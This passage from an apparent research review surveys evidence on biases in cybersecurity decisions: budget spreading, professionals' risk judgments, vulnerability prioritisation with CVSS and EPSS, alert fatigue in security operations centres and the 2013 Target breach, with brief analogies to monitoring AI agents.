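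The researchers tested the software on attack graphs of systems including an industrial control system, an online shop and an electricity grid. They compared the losses under its single-decision plan with those of a group of defenders, half of them unbiased and half biased, with an a between 0.4 and 1. The group's losses were 1.3 to 5.9 times as large, depending on the system. A defender with an a of 0.4 had losses up to 18.7 times as large as those under the software's plan.

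All these gains come from simulations in which users accept every recommendation. The 145 students never used the software. The gains also depend on how biased the researchers assume defenders to be. If real defenders resemble the students in the other experiment, only a minority have a value of a near 0.4, so the largest gains would apply to very few people.

The simulated learning is even further from what the students experienced, because after each round the simulated defender learns the plan's true expected loss, not just whether one attack succeeded, and the unbiased plan is always among the options. The defender still took about 400 rounds on average to start choosing that plan 95% of the time.

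Learning the attacker's habits helps most against an attacker who keeps making the same choices. In the simulated online shop, it cut the success rate of an attacker who always repeats the same path from 12.4% to 0.7%. In the industrial control system, the attacker switched to whichever path they had used least, and learning did no better than an older method that puts the budget on the smallest set of edges that cuts every path. Both methods held the attacker's success rate to 3.5%.

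Abdallah and colleagues also tried an older method, based on the principle of defence in depth, that divides resources equally over every edge an attacker could use. In a single round in the online shop, 28% of attacks succeeded under this method, compared with 12% under the unbiased plan. Some people may spread a budget because they have learned this rule, rather than because they misunderstand the graph. The rule also makes more sense outside the laboratory. The students had exact tables of what each unit would buy, but a manager who doubts the estimates for individual edges has good reason not to put the whole budget on one of them.

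### Which biases appear in other experiments?

*Choosing Protection* (Ben Yaakov, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also found spreading, though in a looser form. In the experiment, 98 engineering students invested in a firewall, which blocked some malicious messages; a detection system, which warned about suspicious ones; and insurance, which covered part of any damage. They could put up to 10 points into each, and then sorted 30 messages into malicious and harmless. They did this six times, for points.

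Each student was in one of four conditions. In three, the best plan was to put 10 points into one of the measures and nothing into the others. In the fourth, the best plan was to invest nothing. Students avoided these extremes. They put an average of 6 points into the firewall when 10 was best, and about 3 in two of the conditions where it was not worth buying. They treated insurance similarly. They could evidently tell a good firewall or insurance policy from a bad one but did not adjust their investment enough. As with the cross-link, random errors would also move the averages away from the best amounts, because those were always at one end of the scale.

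Students put more into the detection system than into either of the other measures, 6.7 points on average, and the amount did not differ significantly between the condition where the system was worth buying and those where it was not. Spending on it rose from 5.4 points in the first session to about 7 in the second, whatever the system's quality, and then stayed roughly level. Ben Yaakov and colleagues conclude that people over-invest in information about threats even when it is practically useless. The Purdue experiments could not have revealed this bias, since every edge there offered the same kind of protection. If the bias holds more widely, an organisation could be too willing to buy another monitor for its AI agents without checking how much the monitor improves decisions.

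There is less evidence that people spread their resources in every kind of contest. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2019) describes a game in which the attacker needs to win only one of several targets and the defender has to hold them all. In one version, the attacker should in theory divide their forces equally, but almost 45% of the time attackers put everything into a single randomly chosen target. So people can concentrate too much as well as too little, and which they do seems to depend on the task or role.

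An earlier pilot is too small to support firm conclusions. In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang watched seven players choose between protection and insurance over 150 five-second rounds. The players kept experimenting, and none of the three games settled into an outcome that the theory predicted. Some players seemed reluctant to raise protection without also raising insurance, which resembles spreading a budget, but nobody had told them how the game worked.

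There is much less evidence that people prefer to stop attacks early or late than that they spread their budget. The preference appeared in one experiment, where the researchers noticed it only after looking at the results, and none of the other experiments here tests it. The finding that people learn little has broader support. Feedback produced small improvements at Purdue, and the engineering students did not move systematically towards the best investments over six sessions.

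## Do security professionals and organisations make the same mistakes?

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was a student. Security professionals deal with risk for a living, so they might avoid the same errors or grow out of them. The studies of professionals used gambles, hypothetical security choices and a simulation instead of attack graphs, so they are better evidence of how professionals judge risk than of whether professionals spread a budget too thinly.

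### What professionals would pay to avoid a loss

In *Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision-making*, Mersinas (2016) put the same questions to 58 students and 59 security professionals, who had worked in the industry for 9.6 years on average. In one question, participants stated the most they would pay to avoid a 5% chance of losing $50. Someone who minimises expected loss would pay no more than $2.50. Other versions gave only ranges, such as a 0% to 10% chance of losing $20 to $80. Economists call this vagueness ambiguity.

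| Chance of losing $50 | Expected loss | Students would pay | Professionals would pay | Students, ranges only | Professionals, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $9.97 | $6.71 | $16.19 | $8.34 |
| 15% | $7.50 | $12.81 | $9.92 | $18.59 | $13.81 |
| 50% | $25.00 | $23.93 | $22.81 | $24.22 | $25.64 |

Security professionals and students would both overpay to avoid the smaller risks, but the professionals would overpay by less. The professionals' average offer was closer to the expected loss than the students' in 13 of the 15 gambles that Mersinas asked people to price. When people knew that the chance of loss was exactly 50%, both groups offered slightly less than the expected loss, as prospect theory predicts, though neither difference was statistically significant. Ambiguity about the odds raised the professionals' offers at all three levels of risk. It clearly raised the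 students' offers only at the two lower levels, but by more than it raised the professionals'.

If probability weighting alone explained these offers, the professionals' averages for the exact gambles would imply a value of *a* between 0.64 and 0.75 in Prelec's formula, and the students' offers for the two smaller risks would imply a value below 0.5. But an ordinary dislike of risk could explain part of both premiums, so the true distortion may be milder.

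It is also unclear whether security work caused the difference. The professionals were 39 on average and had taken or were taking a master's course in information security, while the students were 22 on average and came from every department. A $50 loss matters less to someone with a salary. Mersinas also based the payments on a different task, so participants lost no money by making careless offers.

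The professionals were no more consistent than the students. In one part of the experiment they chose between pairs of gambles, and in another they said how much they would pay to avoid each gamble. Depending on the pair and the choice, between 32% and 63% of professionals offered more to avoid the gamble they had chosen than the one they had rejected.

In a follow-up study, *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) asked 78 people, most of them working professionals, what they would pay to halve a risk or remove it. On average, they offered little or no more to remove a risk than to halve it, even though removal is worth twice as much. Halving a 5% chance of losing $50 is worth $1.25, but they offered $8.77 to halve it and about $8.60 to remove it. For a 50% chance of the same loss, they offered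 $11.73 to halve it and about $13 to remove it, although removing it was worth $25.

Probability weighting can't explain this. For someone with an a of 0.6, cutting a risk from 5% to zero should feel more than four times as valuable as cutting it to 2.5%. The participants seem to have named a sum that felt reasonable for dealing with the problem, with little regard for how much of it the money would solve. In scenarios about protecting a $75,000 asset, they offered more for removing the risk completely than for halving it, but never twice as much. A manager who values a partial fix almost as highly as a complete one has a reason to buy many partial fixes, which would spread a budget thinly even if the manager didn't distort probabilities.

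### Familiar questions in security terms

de Wit, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Biases in Security Risk Management*, gave 69 professionals from physical and IT security 13 of the questions on which Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory. On ten of them, their answers did not differ significantly from those of the original respondents. On the other three, they leaned the same way but less strongly. Most then answered similar questions about security incidents. On the nine that allowed a direct comparison, an average of 66% followed the expected bias.

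That percentage overstates how often the professionals were wrong. For example, 75% preferred a 2% chance of 50 incidents to a 1% chance of 100. Both options have the same expected number of incidents, and an organisation that could cope with 50 at once but not 100 would have good reason to choose the first. The professionals therefore need not have ignored the probabilities, as de Wit and colleagues suggest they did.

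The professionals also did better on some questions that resembled their work. When they had to choose between a certain loss of €3,000 and an 80% chance of losing €4,000, 84% took the gamble, which is worse on average. When the choice was between a certain 75 incidents a year and an 80% chance of 100 incidents, only 43% gambled. The questions were hypothetical. The participants also knew the survey was testing Kahneman and Tversky's theory, which may have made some of them more careful.

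*Bias and noise in security risk assessments* (de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder, 2023), a later study, used estimates closer to those that professionals make at work. In it, 166 professionals estimated how likely certain attacks were in the coming year. Those who read about a theft of intellectual property from a drug company put the chance at 57% on average. Others read a version that specified the kind of attacker, the method and COVID-19 research as the target. They put the chance at 70% on average, even though any such theft would also fit the shorter description. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. A second pair of descriptions produced almost no difference, so added detail does not always have this effect.

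In a third case, the professionals saw a general and a more specific account of an attack side by side, and 74.5% judged the specific one more likely. Among those in cybersecurity, 81.6% did. Some may have read the general account as describing an attack with a different aim, which would make their answer less of a mistake.

The disagreement between professionals was larger than the bias. Estimates for the shorter description of the drug company theft ranged from 0% to 100%, and the middle half ranged from 32.5% to 80%. An organisation that asks one person for an estimate may get a very different answer than if it had asked someone else. Averaging several people's estimates would reduce this variation.

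### Does experience help?

In the 2021 survey, neither years of experience nor security training had a significant effect on how often professionals followed the expected biases. In the later study, more experienced people were more often confident in their estimates, but the researchers had no correct answers to check them against.

Professional experience did help people learn in one simulation. In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017), professionals and inexperienced graduate students managed a company's security over five simulated years, dividing spending among prevention, detection and response. New defences took time to become effective, so players who waited for an attack before investing were too late. Across 1,479 runs, the professionals understood these delays no better than the students, but they were better at learning from repeated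 attempts that they had to invest early. Both groups made similar errors in dealing with unpredictable attacks.

The simulation suggests that professionals can learn from good feedback. Their jobs may rarely provide it, because a real manager can't replay five years to see what would have happened with a different budget.

### Is there a bias towards prevention?

A Texas Tech University dissertation, *Investment decisions in acquiring information security measures*, found that people favoured prevention over detection and response by 30% to 60%, although both gave the same return. They also overspent by about 13% of the value of the asset they were protecting, whatever the level of risk.

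*Investment in Information Security Measures* (Safi and Browne, 2015) describes one such experiment, a pilot at the same university. Twenty-one business undergraduates protected a dataset worth $10,000. Each $1,000 they spent, on either prevention or detection, halved the chance of losing it. When they could choose both, the students spent 41% more on prevention than on detection, an average of $1,994 compared with $1,412. They could check the effect of any amount on a calculator before deciding, and they could earn up to $20 for good decisions.

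These students lost nothing by preferring prevention, since any mixture worked equally well, but they spent too much. Halving a 10% chance of losing $10,000 saves only $500 on average, so it isn't worth $1,000. The students spent money in 95% of the cases where the best choice was to spend nothing.

They also spent about the same on prevention as on detection when only one of them was available, so they saw value in detection and favoured prevention only when both were on offer. The labels may have led them to draw on outside knowledge, since in real life prevention avoids the disruption of an attack, while detection still requires someone to respond.

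Other experiments found the opposite. In the security scenarios of Mersinas and colleagues, participants would pay more to halve the damage from a breach than to halve its probability. For a 5% risk to the $75,000 asset, they offered $10,534 to halve the damage and $7,765 to halve the probability. This preference did not appear in the abstract gambles and was not significant when the risk was 50%. The engineering students in the previous section also invested more in a detection system than in a firewall. A general bias towards prevention therefore looks doubtful, especially among professionals.

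### Which software flaws should be fixed first?

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence on how well effort matches danger comes from how organisations fix software flaws. They rarely have time to fix them all, so they must decide which to fix first. They can rank flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, or the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

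*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared severity scores and prediction scores on 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025. It ranked the flaws by each score 30 days after publication and took the top 5% of each ranking, or 1,919 flaws. Over the following 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered a US government catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. The top 5% by prediction score included 16 of them, and the top 5% by severity score included five. A random selection of the same size would have included two on average. Among flaws published in early 2026, severity scores caught four of 11 and prediction scores caught three, too few to say which was better.

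Severity scores do badly partly because so many flaws share the same score. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the list went to flaws tied at 9.8, and the researchers chose among the tied flaws by taking the oldest first. Even the luckiest choice would have caught only nine of the 40, still well short of 16. Reviewers would face the same problem if a monitor gave thousands of AI actions its highest score.

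Prediction scores have serious limits too. More than half of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither list, and over 99% of the flaws on the prediction list did not enter the catalogue in the period. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that before they entered the catalogue, fewer than 20% of 1,226 known exploited flaws had ever scored above 50%, and 22% had no score. The missing scores are a bigger problem than the low ones, because when only one flaw in 1,000 later enters the catalogue, a flaw with a 5% score can still deserve high priority.

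Acting quickly may matter more than either score. Another 92 flaws from the 2025 group had entered the catalogue by day 30, more than twice as many as were added in the next 180 days. A defender could identify those 92 from the catalogue without a prediction, but still needed time to act.

That time is getting scarcer. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new flaws by 13 November 2026. Another count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the flaws to AI-assisted searching. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which would mean roughly 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, against about 670 in 2025. A team able to assess 2,400 flaws a year could have covered 5% of the flaws in 2025 but less than 2.5% of those in 2026.

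The exploited share is much higher than the 0.1% in Martinuz and Ceravolo's sample, partly because they counted only one catalogue and left out the first 30 days. The public tracker Zero Day Clock avoids dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, so the published total has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attackers.

### Bias, or a sensible response to the job?

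Martinuz and Ceravolo compared scoring systems rather than companies, so their results suggest what an organisation loses if it fixes the most severe flaws first, but not why it might do so. Its managers may be confusing severity with the likelihood of an attack, which would be a bias. They may also have reasons unrelated to how they judge probabilities.

| Possible reason for fixing the most severe flaws first | Change that would test it |
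|---|---|
| Managers confuse severity with likelihood | Show them the probability of exploitation beside each severity score |
| A regulator or customer requires fixes above a set severity | Compare the order of repairs before and after the rule changes |
| Managers expect more blame for missing a "critical" flaw | Promise not to blame them if they follow the prediction scores |
| Staff lack information about attacks or their own systems | Give them exploitation data and a list of affected machines |
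| Staff have no time to do more than sort by the default score | Give them a list already sorted by likelihood |

An easier test is to look at the order in which a company fixes flaws with the same score. A rule that requires the company to fix everything above 9 gives it no reason to choose one 9.8 flaw over another. If it starts with the flaws that attackers are more likely to exploit, it is probably following the rule while using what it knows about attackers. If it fixes the tied flaws by date, the rule cannot explain that order. Giving staff a list already sorted by likelihood of attack would show whether they had only lacked time to sort the flaws themselves.

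Researchers would also need to know what the company knows about its own systems, because the order in which it fixes flaws may look irrational from outside but reflect that information. A severe flaw on an isolated machine may be less urgent than a moderate one on a public website. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams need to consider exposure and business impact as well as exploitation.

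Delays in installing security updates are just as hard to interpret. Jalali gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in May 2017, although Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaws in March. Managers who hadn't installed the fix may have underestimated the danger, had too few staff, or feared that the update would break software their business relied on. Maintenance records could help separate these explanations. Two months of testing would suggest fear of disruption, while an update that nobody had opened would suggest overwork or neglect.

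Spending on prevention has a similar range of explanations. Safi and Browne cite the research firm Gartner, which analysed 20 years of data and concluded that companies spend too much on prevention and too little on detection and response. But a detection system is little use to a company with nobody to investigate its alerts. If such a company hired an outside team to investigate alerts and still refused to spend more on detection, a staff shortage would no longer explain its choice.

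Incentives may matter as much as any of this. Jalali notes that managers often stay in a post for a limited time and that their incentives favour short-term protection over long-term planning. A manager who expects to leave in two years gains little from a defence that takes three years to build, so neglecting it would be rational for the manager even though it is bad for the company. To test this, researchers could compare managers whose bonuses depend on security after they leave with those whose bonuses don't.

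Mersinas found signs that people's jobs influence their priorities. He asked professionals to choose between a 10% improvement in a system's security and an equally valuable improvement in its operation. Eight of the 11 in compliance, risk or privacy roles chose security, while 13 of the 16 managers chose operation. People may also pick jobs that suit their existing preferences. Following the same people as they change roles would help separate the two explanations.

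He also tried to create outside pressure by telling half the participants that their answers would get an additional evaluation. This made no difference to their choices, but he considered the test weak because the stakes were low and participants would get no public feedback. A stronger experiment would give professionals the same list of flaws and randomly vary whether they had to defend their choices to a superior, how much time they had and what they knew about recent attacks. Errors that persisted when they had time, good information and no fear of blame would be much better evidence of bias than the order in which a company fixes its software.

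## What do constant false alarms do to security analysts?

Security staff use the term alert fatigue for at least four problems. A team may receive more alerts than it has time to investigate. Analysts may learn to distrust an alarm that is usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. They may also tire during a shift, or burn out over months and leave. These problems can occur separately. For example, a well-rested analyst can still ignore an alarm that was wrong the last hundred times. Researchers know a good deal about the number of alerts, less about distrust, and very little about tiredness and burnout.

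### Too many alerts for the hours available

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from a single SOC between April 2018 and July 2022. This SOC is also the source of the earlier figure of one alert in 10,000. Its nine members protect the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 users.

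Until August 2020, the SOC received about 135,000 alerts on an average day. From December 2020, when it had better detection rules and a system that automatically blocked suspicious addresses, the average was about 25,000. The blocking system dealt with 45% of those, leaving 13,764 a day. If all nine people worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds for each alert.

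The researchers sorted the alerts from the later period by cause. They call an alert a "benign trigger" if it correctly detected the activity its rule describes, but that activity had a legitimate explanation.

| Cause of the alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack, blocked automatically | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
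| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even 0.01% overstates how often these analysts met a successful attack, because the 1,114 alerts came from three attacks in 19 months. One break-in in November 2021 caused 1,101 of the alerts, and the other two attacks caused the remaining 13.

In the November break-in, the attacker got in at 03:42 through a database account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, but no analyst cut off the machine until 07:11. Fatigue could explain the delay, but so could a shortage of staff, because the SOC runs around the clock with fewer people at night. In its records of attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

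Another of the three incidents suggests that large numbers of alerts do not always hide an attack. Somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and the SOC found it even though only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant. The SOC had written a rule for this behaviour after its network alerts missed an earlier case. All three incidents also produced rare combinations of alerts, which a team could use to decide what to look at first.

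Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no useful network alert, so fewer false alarms would not have helped with those. Users noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the other two.

The data come from one SOC with an unusually open network, where researchers log in from all over the world. The proportions may be quite different at a bank. The data also leave out alerts from individual computers, so the true workload was higher.

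### What "99% false positives" refers to

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The 99% is an estimate rather than a measurement, and comes from one analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey respondents' estimates varied widely. One said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

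The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the tool is right about the event, but the organisation has a reason to allow it. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company cannot yet update. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the analyst's 99% were benign triggers. Yang and colleagues' count partly supports this conclusion. Benign triggers were the largest group, but they made up only about half of the alerts, and the researchers could not explain another quarter.

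A more accurate detector would reduce false alarms but not benign triggers. To reduce those, somebody has to tell the system what the organisation permits. Similarly, a rule that flags every deletion by an AI agent will correctly flag the deletions that users asked for.

To tell the cases apart, analysts start with the tools they trust and then compare the alarm with what they know about the network and the business. Much of this knowledge is missing from the alarm. One analyst learned to check customers' working hours after a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday because Friday was a day off there. Another team investigated heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company and found that their customer had just bought it. In a third case, a lot of strange traffic came from a new security tool that another department had installed without telling the analysts.

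Even a SOC's own staff can cause this confusion. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

Analysts cannot always switch off a rule that causes false alarms. One of the Oxford interviewees had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". The same words form a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The rule had to stay on because it could also catch a real attack.

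### Does a false alarm make people ignore the next one?

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the cry-wolf effect as a loss of trust after frequent false alarms, which makes people respond more slowly and less often. Many of these false alarms occur because designers deliberately set the threshold low so that the system misses as little as possible.

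Some of this distrust is rational. Analysts can decide whether to check alarms by comparing expected losses, as they would when deciding whether to block an agent's action. If 25% of alarms are real, checking one takes an hour, and ignoring a real one leads to ten hours of repairs, it is best to check them all, because ignoring them would lead to an average of 2.5 hours of repairs per alarm. If ignoring a real alarm led to only two hours of repairs, the average would be half an hour, and it would be best to ignore them all. As long as the alarms look alike, analysts gain nothing by treating some differently from others.

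*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews earlier studies in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People responded to roughly that share of the alarms. In the example above, responding to a random 25% would take about 2.1 hours per alarm, more than twice as long as checking them all. Other studies in the review found that people who can't check an alarm tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them, which can be the best policy. When people can check, they do so more often if they know the system is unreliable.

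Layman and Roden then tested the effect on a security task with 51 participants, recruited mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided which of 50 alarms to escalate to a senior analyst. Each alarm was about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. A guide listed typical travel times and explained harmless causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. One group's alarms included 25 real ones, compared with only seven for the other group. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

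| Result | 25 of 50 alarms real | 7 of 50 alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The group with more false alarms did not catch significantly fewer of the real alarms, and it took longer over each decision. People who had stopped caring would probably have decided faster and missed more. The extra time may have come from the false alarms, since a harmless alarm may take longer to recognise.

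Precision depends on the share of alarms that are real, so it would have fallen even if both groups had judged alarms in exactly the same way. The researchers emphasise its fall from 80% to 33% and suggest that fewer false alarms would make analysts more accurate. But someone who escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The second group's median was 33% and its mean was 42%. On average, the two groups also got about the same share of all their decisions right, 75% and 76%.

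The experiment was too small and short to rule out a cry-wolf effect. There were only seven real alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and a true nine-point drop in the average score could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Everyone finished within an hour, whereas an analyst may see the same useless alarm for years. Layman and Roden suggest that detection may get worse only when real alarms are much rarer than one in seven.

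Experiments outside security also conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people ignored warnings of road hazards whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which they made little difference.

Analysts in the Oxford interviews distrusted some alarms more than others. They had little respect for alarms that came with no explanation, and much more for rules they had written themselves for the organisation they were protecting. This is sensible if their own rules are right more often. It becomes a bias if an analyst also distrusts a better alarm, or still distrusts a rule after somebody has fixed it, but none of these studies tested whether analysts do this.

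False alarms can also lead people to report too much. An engineer at a company that runs security for other organisations told the Oxford researchers that most analysts are afraid not to pass an alarm on to the customer. A participant in Layman and Roden's experiment admitted to escalating many more alarms than seemed necessary, in case they missed a threat.

### Are false positives a serious problem?

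The strongest dissent comes from SOC staff. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019). Fifteen of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue for their SOC, while one analyst and two managers disagreed. By comparison, among those who discussed network visibility, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers complained that they could not see everything connected to their network.

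Seven of the eight analysts gave the same answer as most managers, so even if managers underestimate a burden that falls on their staff, that can't explain the result. The wording of the question explains more, because something can happen often without being a major problem. In the Oxford survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Alahmadi and colleagues add that analysts may not count benign triggers as false positives, so an analyst with thousands of useless alerts could honestly say that false positives are rare. Five of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees did complain about large volumes of irrelevant data in the feeds that warn them about new threats.

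All 18 participants also said they tune alerts by hand to remove false positives, correcting each alert as they come across it. A SOC that does this well may have few false positives left to complain about. One manager said he could eliminate every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks. The interviews don't show how many attacks these SOCs were missing, and the participants could hardly have known.

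Both interview studies were small and recruited people through personal contacts or cooperative managers, so they can't show how common the problem is. But they give reason to doubt that false alarms overwhelm every SOC. They also suggest that it would be better to survey analysts on how many of the alerts they handled needed no action than to ask about false positives.

### Right decisions, wrong reasons

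Analysts who deal mostly with harmless alerts might learn to recognise them without understanding them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Twelve full-time analysts reviewed six cases from their own SOC, which operates in the German-speaking part of Europe. They used their normal tools and had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true alarm and explain why.

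The 12 analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight could say what it was. In another case, a special firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts correctly called the alarm harmless, but only one knew why, and some said it had just felt normal.

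Four of the six cases were harmless, so an analyst who called everything harmless would have scored 67%, which makes the score of 83% less impressive. With the proportions of harmless cases and real attacks that Yang and colleagues found, the same analyst would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no attacks. On the two real attacks, both of which security software had already stopped, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions. One analyst dismissed an attack, commenting that the action "was prevented, it is OK".

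The explanations may have been poor partly because of the test. Most participants said they had too little time. They also could not consult colleagues and may have had little practice writing down their reasons. The researchers marked strictly, rejecting answers such as "this is suspicious" because they would not help another analyst. But analysts also often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or in the SOC's database of machines. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain the cases well.

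The study shows a risk in relying on a feeling that something is normal. An attacker who copies the developers' usual traffic would give an analyst the same feeling, and 11 of the 12 analysts could not name the rule that made the real traffic harmless. The study can't show that false alarms caused these weak explanations, because every participant saw the same mixture of cases.

### Tiredness and burnout

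Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue to include the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. Their evidence that alert fatigue happens in SOCs comes from what analysts told the Oxford researchers and from similar reports by practitioners. People can usually tell when they are tired, but not how many more attacks they miss as a result.

Layman and Roden's participants made faster decisions as the session went on, which could mean they were tiring or learning the task. Their ratings of effort, frustration and mental demand did not differ significantly between the two groups. But an hour in a computer lab is weak evidence about how analysts perform at the end of a night shift. To measure how accuracy changes during a real shift, a SOC would have to place alerts with known answers at different points in it, keeping the staff the same and the workloads similar.

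Some fieldwork has examined burnout, but it points to causes other than false alarms. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, researchers who studied three SOCs at educational institutions linked burnout to management problems, including how managers assessed analysts' performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which gives even a rested analyst a reason to close alerts quickly, and a manager could easily mistake that haste for fatigue.

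Alahmadi and colleagues argue that the tedious work of checking alarms causes burnout too. That is plausible, but interviewing analysts once can't establish it. Researchers would need to follow analysts for months and see whether those who got more useless alerts were more likely to burn out, after accounting for differences in pay, hours and management.

### How much are industry surveys worth?

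Many claims about alert fatigue rest on surveys, often by companies that sell a remedy, and academic papers then repeat the figures. For example, *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper about blocking attacks, cites earlier figures that a typical company's SOC may receive over 17,000 alerts a week and that more than 51% of them are false positives. If the other 49% were successful attacks, the company would suffer more than 8,000 a week. The surveyed staff must have counted much more than successful attacks as true alerts, perhaps including failed attacks and benign triggers.

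SOCs probably don't have a typical number of alerts either. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied received about 175,000 a week even after its rules improved. In the Oxford survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 a day, while some in large companies received more than 100,000. SOCs also count alerts differently. In Yang and colleagues' study, the SOC's software combined the alerts from a scan of hundreds of machines into one. When the researchers separated the combined alerts, the total rose from 14 million to 49 million.

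*How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*, a web page by Vectra AI, which sells attack detection, cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS and the security company Anvilogic. In the survey, 59% of teams tracked their false positive rates but only 14% made reducing them a priority. Vectra AI presents this as teams measuring a problem without acting on it. The result is equally consistent with Kokulu and colleagues' finding that most SOC staff don't consider false positives a major problem.

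Such surveys can still show what security teams say they worry about, and changes between repeated surveys may be informative if the questions stay the same. They are poor evidence of how many alerts are false, and worse evidence of how many attacks analysts miss because of false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues grade evidence from vendors separately from peer-reviewed field studies.

### The alerts at Target

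Writers on alert fatigue often cite the theft of customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Attackers stole 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, reconstructs the warnings. A detection system made by FireEye raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed software for moving the stolen data, and again around 2 December, when they updated the software and began sending data out. Target's security team neither acted on the alerts nor let the system delete the software automatically. The Department of Justice told Target about the theft on 12 December.

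The report is official, but it relies on press coverage and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation. Its account of the FireEye alerts comes from an article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*. A Target spokeswoman quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* confirmed that the security team had seen and evaluated some of the attackers' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up".

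Nobody has publicly established why the team made that decision. The Senate staff wrote only that the team could possibly have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and did not say how often it raised alarms. Another possible explanation is that the alert's generic name, "malware.binary", gave the team little information about the danger. Alahmadi and colleagues, citing press reports, write that a team in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. If so, the first analysts to see the alert took it seriously.

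Earlier false alarms may have had more effect by influencing Target's decision to turn off automatic deletion. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that security experts interviewed by Reuters said most FireEye customers also turned it off, because the system sometimes mistook harmless data for malicious software and interrupted email and web traffic. The experts were describing customers in general, not explaining Target's decision.

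Banks later sued Target for negligence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2014), partly over a security feature that they said Target had disabled. The judge let the negligence claim go ahead because the banks had "plausibly pled" it, Courthouse News reported. That ruling did not settle the matter, because a judge at that stage asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

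The Target case shows that a company can buy a working detector, receive its warnings in time to limit the damage and still do nothing. Alert fatigue may not have been the cause, although *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, uses the case to illustrate "the operational risk of drowning in noise". The case is well known because the ignored alert was real. Target's team may have correctly dismissed thousands of similar alerts, and outsiders who don't know how many can't tell whether the decision was careless or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

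## Why do people miss rare threats even while looking for them?

The analysts in the previous section had to decide whether to believe an alarm. People can also miss a threat while actively searching for one, and they miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, after their usual word for the base rate. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which detection falls the longer people watch, although a long, uneventful shift could produce both.

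### What happens when targets become rare

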